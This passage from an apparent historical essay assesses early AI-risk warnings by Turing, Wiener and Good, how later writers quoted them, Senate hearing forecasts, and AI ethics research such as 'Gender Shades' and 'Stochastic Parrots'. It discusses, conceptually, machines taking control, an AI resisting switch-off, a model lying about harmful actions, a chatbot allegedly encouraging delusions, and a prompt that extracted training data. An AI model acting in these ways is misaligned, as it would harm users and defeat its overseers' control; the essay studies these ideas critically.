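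Later scholars have often not taken the passages about control seriously. Jack Copeland, who edited a standard collection of Turing's papers, called them "comic-strip stuff". In *Mocking AI Panic*, Proudfoot (2015) thought Turing was gently making fun of people who feared machines, though with a serious edge. The article compares him with Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who had declared in 2014 that creating AI might be the last big event in human history. Eight years after Proudfoot's article, Russell quoted some of the same words from Turing as a warning about the danger of AI.

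Proudfoot's quotation joins two remarks that Turing never made together. It gives his estimate of "within the next millennium", from the Third Programme talk, and continues, "And then, he said", with the line about machines taking control, from the lecture to the '51 Society. Turing might well have accepted the combination.

A more recent interpretation is that the jokes satirised intellectuals who were comfortable in their positions. In 1947 Turing told the London Mathematical Society that the "masters" who planned a computer's work might refuse to let it replace them, and might protect themselves with "well chosen gibberish". On this view, he rather looked forward to machines that would humble such people and perhaps spread power more evenly. This explains the joke about professors losing their jobs, which other interpreters treat as decoration, and fits the similar remarks he made every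 year from 1947 to 1951. It is harder to reconcile with his May 1951 broadcast, in which he spoke of a danger to the whole species.

Turing's humour does not show that he was insincere. Denis Williams, a mathematician who knew him at Cambridge, recalled that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Turing repeatedly said, often to hostile audiences, that machines could become more intelligent than people, so he almost certainly believed it. There is far less evidence that he wanted anyone to act on it. His only suggestion was to switch off the power occasionally, and he did not ask for laws, a delay or research into keeping control.

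Russell's claim that Turing "warned" in 1951 is therefore true in a limited sense, because Turing said that something dangerous could happen. But Russell also presented the quotation as Turing's answer to how people can keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves, a question Turing did not discuss in the lecture. Russell has worked on that question for a decade, so senators had much better reason to listen to him about it than to Turing.

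### Turing's name at later events

The British government held its first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Turing earned his reputation by breaking German codes. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union agreed there refers to possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but it does not mention Turing. The venue linked the warning to his reputation without quoting him, though his success at codebreaking is very little evidence of his judgement of risks from AI.

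Tegmark had already cited Turing's warning as the pause letter's six months ran out. In May 2024, around the time of the next summit, in Seoul, he made another argument to The Guardian. When Fermi built his reactor in 1942, Tegmark said, leading physicists were alarmed because they knew the biggest obstacle to an atomic bomb had gone. He thought models that could pass the Turing test were the same kind of warning sign about AI that people could lose control of.

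This version relies on an event rather than a prediction, so it avoids most of the problems with old quotations. It assumes instead that fluent conversation is a precursor to uncontrollable AI, as the chain reaction was to the bomb. In 1942 physicists had a detailed theory of how to get from a chain reaction to a bomb. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, and Turing proposed his game to settle an argument about thinking, without suggesting that people should be alarmed if a machine passed it.

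### How the hearing's own forecasts have done

The witnesses also made their own forecasts on 25 July 2023. These are a better test of judgement than lines from 1951, because the whole transcript survives and nobody chose them after seeing which came true.

Russell wrote that adding more data and computing power was "unlikely by itself to lead to AGI". He supported this with a list of things language models could not do, but much of the list was out of date by late 2026.

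- **Thinking before answering.** Russell wrote that a model could not deliberate for long, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then has to produce output. Since 2024 developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each new step goes through the layers again, which gets around the limit.
- **Planning.** He said the models had difficulty with complex plans. AI agents now often complete programming jobs that would occupy a skilled person for a day or longer.
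- **Arithmetic.** He noted that they still got multi-digit addition wrong after seeing millions of examples. Current models can work through a sum in steps or write a short program to do it.
- **Memory.** He said they had none beyond the text in front of them. This is still partly true, since a model does not normally change its parameters during a conversation, but agents can keep notes and consult them later.
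- **Discovery.** Russell's example was LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves after centuries of advances in physics. He saw "not even the beginning of an idea" of how a language model could do something similar. No AI has built a LIGO, but AI systems have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, which is at least a beginning.

Russell described the models of 2023 quite accurately. He also told the senators not to be complacent, because many research groups were trying to get around the models' weaknesses. He quoted Hassabis's prediction, which proved right, that the chatbots of that summer would look trivial "in maybe a couple of years' time".

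The forecast about scaling is harder to judge because of the words "by itself". Developers built larger models, but they also added tools, long chains of reasoning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. One could give these additions most of the credit and conclude that Russell was right, or argue that the systems are still fundamentally language models and improved without the new design he thought necessary, one that would guarantee a consistent picture of the world. AGI has not clearly arrived either, because current systems still fall short of people in some respects, such as making sense of what they see.

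By 2023 Russell had worked on AI for more than 40 years, yet he gave little sign of expecting so many of these limits to disappear within about three years. This is stronger support for his advice to prepare early than the Rutherford story, because it concerns AI itself and an expert who was trying to be careful.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the hearing's most specific forecast. He said that AI systems could already supply some of the specialist knowledge needed to misuse biology, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that they would supply the rest, and so allow many more people to carry out large attacks. He later gave the years as "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", and said that without restraints in place by then "we're going to have a really bad time". Blumenthal, drawing on the written testimony, had already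 shortened the range to two years in his opening statement.

By late 2026, no large AI-assisted biological attack was publicly known. That does not refute Amodei, because he forecast a capability and a risk, and made the bad outcome conditional on a lack of restraints. Companies did introduce some restraints. In May 2025, within the period his forecast covered, Anthropic released a model with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with only basic training. OpenAI took similar precautions with a model that July.

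These decisions suggest that Amodei was roughly right about when the companies would start to treat the danger as real. They are weaker evidence that the danger had arrived, because Anthropic both made the forecast and judged its own model, and because failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists. Amodei had asked the senators to require tests, including tests by outsiders, which would have made the forecast easier to check. He told them that regulators were "shooting in the dark" until there was a process for measuring what a model could do.

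## Quotations from Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good

Histories of AI risk often quote Turing's remark alongside Norbert Wiener's 1960 sentence about the purposes people put into machines and I. J. Good's 1965 description of an "intelligence explosion". Turing had mostly wanted to start an argument, but Wiener wanted to alarm people. In an autobiographical passage quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he recalled moving from "the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity" about the new machines and their dangers.

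### Wiener's sentence about purpose

Wiener adapted *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) from a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. In it, he attacked the comforting belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People who believed this tended to assume they could always step in and correct a machine.

Wiener's main evidence against the belief was a checkers program developed at IBM. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. The IBM program also stopped from time to time to review earlier games and work out which weights would have best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that person had not foreseen.

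Wiener next argued that the designer of a fast machine may understand what it is doing only after it has finished, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before braking. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient falls over. This is a good reply to Turing's suggestion of turning off the power at strategic moments, because the operator may not realize in time that the machine needs to be turned off.

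He then turned to stories in which magic does exactly what people ask. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In one of Wiener's own examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody wants. He also thought learning machines would probably help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, so they would have to train on war games. If the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points but sacrifice "national survival".

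In his famous sentence, Wiener wrote that if people use a machine that they cannot effectively stop, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People who quote only the end of the sentence omit the condition about speed, which matters a good deal because a wrong purpose is mainly dangerous when nobody can correct it in time. The owner of the bottle factory could avoid bankruptcy by checking the warehouse once a month.

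AI risk advocates also believe that people may be unable to intervene, but usually because they expect a very capable system to resist being switched off. Wiener's concern did not depend on machines resisting or being cleverer than people. He thought the brain would remain better than any machine at some level "for a long time at least". He also worried about more capable machines, and wrote that the machine dominance foreseen by Samuel Butler came nearer as machines improved. He compared the problem to slavery, in which the owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and completely obedient but cannot have both.

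*Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, notes a "strong overlap" between the article and that forum's discussions of AI risk. The overlap is real, and it is fair to quote Wiener on alignment. He is less suitable to quote on extinction by a superintelligence, which he did not describe. He wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with what the machines could do, and he rejected the assumption that it is always better to rush ahead with new powers, but he did not propose a law or a halt.

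### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September, reusing Wiener's title and adding "A Refutation". He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer set. He allowed that a machine might one day change its own rules, or even design a better machine, but only after someone had told it how to proceed.

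Much of this missed Wiener's point. The magic in his stories is dangerous because it is obedient, and a machine with no will at all can still carry out a badly stated instruction. Samuel's argument was stronger when applied to the machines of the day. His program played checkers, he had written its learning rules, and he could switch it off at any time. His account fits current AI systems less well, because their developers choose the data and the training method but do not write the resulting strategies and often cannot explain them.

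Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he praised an earlier paper by Wiener as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article, because Wiener had seen no great harm in computers when he wrote the earlier one.

The exchange makes it hard to say that Wiener's warning was simply ignored. One of the few people who had built a learning machine read it, considered it and rejected it in print within about four months. The general press took up the same fears. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in Fortune, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice, a story Wiener had also used, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. If Wiener was right, the failure was mostly that people heard his warning and misjudged it,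 and repeating it more loudly would not necessarily have helped.

### Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment

Wiener had made a much more definite prediction a decade earlier in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where he expected "an abrupt and final cessation of the demand" for purely repetitive factory labour. He thought the resulting unemployment would make the Depression of the 1930s look like a pleasant joke. In a press report from the period, which Afflictor reposted, he estimated that the new tools would need "10 or 20 years to come into their own", or less if there was a war with Russia. In an unpublished 1949 essay, described in a New York Times article that BeyondTHC reposted, he warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories kept valuing people as they did.

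The forecast was wrong. In 1969, near the end of the 20 years, US unemployment averaged 3.5%, and manufacturers employed more people than they had in 1950. Computers spread through factories far more slowly than Wiener had expected. An article from the 1960s in The New York Review of Books cited a Labor Department study of the country's 36 largest industries, which found that only 14 might use computers to control production in the coming decade. Eight of those, such as oil refining, were already highly mechanised.

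This warning was also heard. In 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, to warn him about automation. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes how Reuther pressed employers for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give them less reason to replace workers with machines, and later called for federal job training and aid to distressed communities. Automation was by then "a hot topic" among journalists, social scientists and policymakers, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*, and in 1962 Congress passed a law to retrain displaced workers.

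These measures may have done some good, but they were probably too small to have prevented a second Depression. Experts at the time disagreed about whether automation or weak demand was causing unemployment. Unemployment fell when demand grew strongly later in the decade, which suggests that weak demand had been the larger problem.

The false alarm may also have made later warnings less credible. Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now* gives the unrealized fears of the 1950s as one reason economists became so sure that technology does not reduce overall employment. It also describes how the economist Lawrence Summers learned as a student that only "stupid people" worried about this, but later began to wonder whether they had been right.

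Wiener was more cautious about dates by 1960. He reported that friends expected a chess program of master strength in 10 to 25 years, but he would not make such a prediction himself because he was not a chess expert. A program first earned a master's rating in 1983, within that range.

In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum credits Wiener with "impressive foresight" about the social and ethical effects of computers. This is a reasonable description of the questions Wiener asked. But anyone who cites his record as a reason to trust his warning about machine purposes should also count his unemployment forecast. The forecast does not undermine the argument about purposes, which never depended on when factories would automate.

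### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good, a statistician, gave an earlier version of his famous passage in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, and in one respect it was more alarming. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would no longer need to work. The explosion might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He said the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

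A year before Wiener's Chicago lecture, Good had combined the idea of machines that improve themselves with the need to give them the right goal. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, presents this as a mechanism for "dangerous machine takeover". The timeline's quotation includes the mention of Utopia, which shows that Good thought the outcome could be good or bad.

Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought no artificial brain would be very useful until it was close to the critical size, so there would be little time between having no very good machines and having a great many. He proposed continuing to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because early partial successes would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This argument is nearly the opposite of the case for a pause, and is similar to the one OpenAI made for gradual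 releases in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

The version that people usually quote is from 1965, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
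4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows easily from the first two, as long as better machines are possible. The fourth needs a further assumption about how hard each improvement is. If the first machine raises its ability by 10 points, the next by only 5, the next by 2.5, and so on, the gains continue forever but total less than 20 points. If each improvement instead makes the next one easier, ability grows faster and faster. Good gave no argument to rule out shrinking gains, so "unquestionably" was too strong, though an explosion may still be likely.

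Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He seems to have assumed that people would not work out how to control the machine by themselves and would have to ask it. But this hope has a serious problem, because they could rely on the machine's answer only if it was already trying to help them. Making sure of that is most of what researchers now mean by alignment.

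### What Good wanted and when he expected it

Good opened the 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine," which would surprise most people who know only the passage on the explosion. He did not defend this claim at length. Later in the paper he said that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve problems "created by microbes and men".

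Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth £100 billion or more to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant.

Good therefore saw roughly the danger that AI risk advocates describe, but he still wanted people to build the machine soon because he thought doing without it was more dangerous. Writers can legitimately borrow his argument about the intelligence explosion and reject his policy, but it is misleading to list him among those who urged restraint in 1965.

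In his conclusions, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In the IBM lecture he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if people managed it within a century at all. That put it between about 1972 and 1989. Neither forecast came true. As of late 2026 no machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so the 1965 forecast was off by more than 25 years.

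Good did much better at predicting the technical route. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once, to learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement, and to handle ordinary language very well. Apart from his suggestion that the artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters, this closely matches how the field developed. It is the most impressive prediction in the paper, but people seldom quote it, perhaps because it isn't frightening. It also has little bearing on whether an intelligence explosion will happen or whether the machine will be docile.

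### Good's change of mind

Late in life Good came to think that the ultraintelligent machine would probably be a disaster. The evidence comes from *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from *Our Final Invention*, a book on the dangers of AI by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award and asked him for a biography, which nobody read out at the ceremony. After Good's death in 2009, his long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton, recalled that he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and gave Barrat a copy of the biography.

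Good wrote playfully about himself in the third person. He quoted the opening line of the 1965 paper, said it dated from the Cold War, and wrote that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

This is decent evidence of the reversal. Pendleton remembered the change before finding the document, and the wording is specific. But it consists of a few sentences in an unpublished note, made public by an author with a strong view, and "suspects" is a mild word. In 2005 Virginia Tech, where Good had been a professor, reissued the 1965 paper with "survival" still in the first sentence. The reissue gave readers no hint of the reversal, but it is hardly evidence against it, since the university was reprinting an old text.

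Barrat, who had thought of Good as an optimist, calls the note a U-turn. The change looks smaller in light of the IBM lecture, where Good had named extermination as a possible outcome forty years earlier. He seems to have changed his mind about which outcome was likelier. The reason he gave was rivalry between countries, not anything he had learned about machines. Good was a distinguished statistician, but his opinion on international politics deserves no special weight.

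### Who quoted them between 2023 and 2025

The pause letter, the extinction statement and the Right to Warn letter do not name Wiener or Good, but the pause letter's first note cites books that quote them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes what it calls Good's "oft-quoted passage", and an extract on Bookmate shows that Bostrom kept the condition about docility. Russell's *Human Compatible* quotes Wiener on purposes.

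Russell had taken the title of his 2019 essay, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", from Wiener, and he built his 2023 Senate testimony on the same point. This was the fairest use anyone made of Wiener or Good in the period, because Russell adopted Wiener's reasoning and extended it to machines that resist interference, so the senators could judge the argument regardless of who first made it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put Good's passage at the head of a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), an essay series that urged the US government to take charge of the race to superintelligence. He ended the quotation at "the last invention that man need ever make", replacing Good's comma and the condition that followed with a full stop. The cut makes Good sound certain about a claim he had hedged, though Aschenbrenner was not hiding the danger, since a later chapter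 covers controlling superintelligence. Aschenbrenner also thought AGI plausible by 2027, and readers weighing that date had good reason to want to know that Good had attached a date to the same argument and been wrong.

Dan Hendrycks, who had organised the extinction statement, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI. They quoted Turing's line about "our feeble powers" and wrote that Good had "warned" of an explosion that would leave people behind. They described the mechanism accurately, but while "warned" fits Good's 1958 lecture and 1998 note quite well, it does not fit his 1965 paper, in which he called for the machine's early construction. The 1998 note would have suited them better, because they were writing about competition between states, which Good had come to fear.

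Barrat took Good's phrase as the title of a second book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, in September 2025. His earlier book gives more of the context than any other popular account, including the opening sentence, the condition and the reversal. He complains there that people who quote Good almost always leave out the first two. This is too strong a claim about the condition, which also appears in Bostrom, Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* and Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity (available as The Decoder's *The Coming Technological Singularity*). Vinge also prints Good's forecast, then says that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences", which describes the 1965 paper more accurately than calling it a warning.

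Quotation websites are less careful, though their cuts don't all favour one side. The page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* on organism.earth drops the condition but keeps the opening sentence and the forecast, so a reader would think Good was a confident enthusiast. SuperintelligenceRecord, an anonymous and undated tracker of failed predictions, prints only the forecast and marks it as incorrect because the century ended without such a machine. But Good gave a probability, which one miss cannot refute. The missed date also counts much more against his sense of timing than against his argument that a machine able to design machines could improve on itself.

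## AI ethics researchers' claim to have warned first

AI ethics researchers tell a different history from the one that runs through Turing, Wiener and Good. In their version, the warnings that mattered were about harm AI was already doing, and they came largely from women and people of colour, whom companies ignored or punished. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), reprinted from the magazine's US edition, gives the fullest account of this claim and profiles five researchers. Its subtitle says the warning signs "have been there all along", and its last line is "This time, let's listen."

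The argument has the same form as Russell's appeal to Turing, but it has the advantage that anyone can check whether the researchers were right, because many of the harms have already happened.

### "Gender Shades"

When Joy Buolamwini was a computer science student, face-detection software often failed to find her dark-skinned face. A few years later it failed again, so she put on a white Halloween mask, and the software detected the mask. She began testing commercial products and asked Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, to work with her.

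In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined the collections of faces that researchers used to test facial analysis software. The US government had released one in 2015 that was meant to be geographically diverse, but 79.6% of the people in it had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A product could fail on those women and still score well. They therefore gathered official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The researchers then ran the photographs through three products that classify faces as male or female, and recorded how often each was wrong.

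| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The products were right for between 88% and 94% of all the faces, but darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the sample, accounted for well over half of each product's errors. To test whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and members' skin tones varied widely, and found the same pattern. They acknowledged that skin colour might not be the whole cause, because it may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

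The study measured errors in software that was in use at the time, so nobody has to rely on Buolamwini and Gebru's memory of what they foresaw. But it covered less than some later accounts suggest. The Rolling Stone article compares the 34.7% error rate with 0.8% for "white men", although the study sorted people by skin type, not race, and the two figures come from different companies' products. The article then turns to wrongful arrests. The study tested software that guesses a person's sex, while police use software that matches a face to a named person, a task Buolamwini and Gebru left to future research.

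"Gender Shades" (2018) probably contains the clearest case of a warning about AI that was specific, early and correct. Its introduction said that someone could be falsely accused because software had confidently misidentified a person in security footage. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial recognition software made that mistake. By then, the US standards agency NIST had tested 189 face-matching algorithms and reported that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones.

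It is less clear that people ignored the warning. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, all three companies from the first study had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% of those women. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020. The complaint that warnings were ignored applies better to the police, since officers in Detroit arrested Porcha Woodruff on another false match in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for 11 hours.

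### What "Stochastic Parrots" warned about

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models could be too big. They wrote most of the paper in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. A "stochastic parrot" is their name for a system that strings words together according to how often they occur together, without any reference to what they mean. Their main warnings were:

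- **Energy and money.** Training ever larger models uses a great deal of electricity, and the people whom climate change hurts first gain least from the models.
- **Bias.** Text from the web overrepresents some people's views. OpenAI chose the training data for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men.
- **Undocumented data.** Developers collect more text than anyone can describe, so nobody can trace a harm to its source.
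- **Abuse.** People could generate term papers or fill extremist message boards with invented supporters.
- **Misplaced trust.** Readers take fluent text as meaningful even when nobody is accountable for it. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".
- **Privacy.** Models can reveal personal details from their training data, and larger models do so more readily.
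- **Imitating people.** Applications that convincingly mimic humans "bring risk of extreme harms".

The last warning, in the paper's final paragraph, now looks like one of the most perceptive, but readers in 2021 may have noticed other things. The University of Washington's announcement in UW News that March led with racism and environmental damage. Fischhoff's experiment on the Gurkha war would lead us to expect this difference between readers then and now.

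In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, Gebru told Fortune (2022) that she and her co-authors had wanted to warn people against the rush to larger models, so the claim to have warned early does not depend on hindsight. The many researchers they cited also deserve credit, since the paper is largely a review and much of its material on bias had already been published.

### The dismissals at Google

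Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team when they worked on the paper. According to Rolling Stone India, Gebru says it had passed the usual internal review when Google told its employees to remove their names. She offered to do so if Google revealed who had criticised the paper and made its review process more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would consider resigning. She also emailed women at Google Brain, the company's main AI team, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices".

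Google ended Gebru's employment on 2 December 2020. She says the company fired her, but Google has maintained that she resigned. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a protest petition by 15 December. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, whom it accused of moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. The published paper lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

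Few AI risk advocates can point to anything comparable. The dismissals are good evidence that criticising a technology central to Google's business was dangerous for even a senior researcher's career, but they don't show that the criticism was correct. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, conceded that the paper "surveyed valid concerns" but said it "ignored too much relevant research", particularly on energy.

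Dean had an obvious interest in saying so, but he had a point about energy. The paper repeated an outside estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. In April 2021 Google researchers, including Dean, put the true figure at about 3.2 tonnes. Google had not published that figure when Bender and colleagues wrote, so they could hardly have known it.

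Google punished the people who gave the warning, but their dismissals gave the paper far more readers than it would otherwise have had.

### The reply to the pause letter

The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots". Three days after the letter appeared, the paper's four listed authors replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that the letter ignored harm already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media was spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power. They called it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" (English text quoted in Axbom's *I also urge you to read this just-published message*, 2023).

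DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* connects this fantasy with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. It calls for laws that would make companies label synthetic media, document their training data and take responsibility for what their products generate. It also calls for giving a say to the people AI affects most, such as migrants at automated borders, artists and gig workers. Its summary attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

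In the reply, the authors slightly overstated their own record. They agreed with the letter's call for watermarks in synthetic media and said they had proposed this in 2021, according to Fox Business. In the paper, they had only asked whether developers could build models whose text carried a watermark. The reply also lists the exploitation of workers first among the harms, but the paper's conclusion doesn't include it among the costs and risks.

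Gebru also complained, in a post quoted by ForkLog, that the letter's authors "basically say the opposite of what we say". She said one of the paper's main points was that it is harmful to claim language models have human-competitive intelligence. The paper does warn against hype, and the two documents do conflict on what models can do, but their recommendations are closer than Gebru allowed. Bender and colleagues had asked the field to consider backing away from ever larger models, and the letter's proposed halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have made the companies do that for six months.

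### Hinton's comparison

In May 2023, Hinton left Google and began warning about machines that outsmart people. In *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), Mitchell said she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade of influence at Google, especially after Gebru lost her job. She called it a privilege that he could skip over discrimination and non-consensual pornography to worry about "something farther off".

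When CNN's Jake Tapper asked Hinton about this, he said Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over. He later told Rolling Stone that he had not dealt with Gebru at Google and had kept quiet about her dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He still thought machines replacing people was the more serious threat to humanity, but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

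Hinton compared how bad the outcomes would be, and extinction would clearly be worse than discrimination. Deciding what to work on also requires knowing how likely each outcome is and whether anything can be done about it. The harm that concerns Gebru is certain, and it can be reduced, as companies did with face software within about a year of a critical study.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team until Musk bought the company, told Rolling Stone that people who fear extinction are mostly wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, so they think the biggest problem is whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon. She has a point. Buolamwini noticed a fault that her lighter-skinned colleagues could easily miss, which is a good reason to have a wider range of people test AI. But people's circumstances only help explain which dangers they notice, and a danger that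 mainly worries rich men may still be real.

The article also gives thin evidence for the foresight it credits to some of its subjects. Safiya Noble, who documented racist search results in a 2018 book, suspected as early as 2009 that Google was scanning library books for purposes beyond search, and now thinks the scans may have helped to train its chatbot. She may be right, but this is unconfirmed. Google replied only that it trains its models on data from the open web, and its report on PaLM 2, a model it used for the chatbot, lists books among the training data without showing that they came from libraries.

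### Mitchell's testimony

On 17 September 2024 Mitchell testified at the same hearing as Saunders, before the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Altman. Mitchell (2024), in *Oversight of AI*, described foresight as a skill that some people have more of than others, and that developers can practise. Unlike most people in this history, she did not ask to be believed because she had been right before. She also did not mention her dismissal.

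Her example came from 2015, when she worked at Microsoft on software that described photographs. When she ran it on a series of pictures of an oil depot explosion that had injured dozens of people, it produced a comment about how great the scene was, because its training data contained too many cheerful captions. She began to think that developers were overlooking whom their work might hurt.

She drew up a chart to help them. A developer lists the system's intended and unintended users and the other people it will affect, then works out what happens to each group when someone uses the system as planned, in an unplanned way, or for something it cannot do. Companies rarely reward such work, she wrote, because "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". She wanted the government to require evidence of this work before companies deploy a system, and offered "Stochastic Parrots"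 as an example.

This is a better use of foresight than quoting an old warning. If companies had to file such charts before each launch, a regulator could later count how many predicted harms occurred, how many did not, and which harms nobody predicted. That record would include false alarms, which collections of famous warnings leave out.

Mitchell also thought that current harms and existential risk had largely the same solutions. She argued that developers should test how training data affects behaviour, because a model is most likely to do something dangerous, such as activate weapons and lie about it, if its data contains similar content. This seems right for bomb-making instructions, but it fits less well with Russell's worry about machines that resist interference, because a machine can learn to do that without written examples. Developers also now train models partly by rewarding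 results, so the original text is a less complete guide to what the models will do.

### Which warnings held up

Bender and colleagues' warning about bias has held up well. They had written that developers could filter out slurs but would find subtler prejudice harder to remove. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English and asked for judgements about the writers. The models assigned writers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and more often chose the death penalty for them in a hypothetical murder case. The same models were much more positive when the prompt named the race openly, because developers had trained them to avoid overt prejudice without removing the underlying bias.

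The complaint about undocumented data and the warning about privacy also still apply. OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's training data, and in 2023 researchers extracted people's contact details from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat the word "poem" forever.

The record on synthetic text is more mixed. Students were using ChatGPT for term papers within weeks of its release. AI-generated political deception has been less widespread than many people feared, at least where anyone has measured it. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024. There is also little public evidence that extremists have filled message boards with invented recruits, which was the paper's most detailed scenario of deliberate abuse.

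Harm to chatbot users may prove to be the most serious of these problems. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. The courts have not yet ruled. Bender and colleagues deserve credit for warning about machines that imitate people, but their examples were mostly of readers mistaking generated text for the words of an accountable author. They did not describe a user who confides for months in what the user knows is a program.

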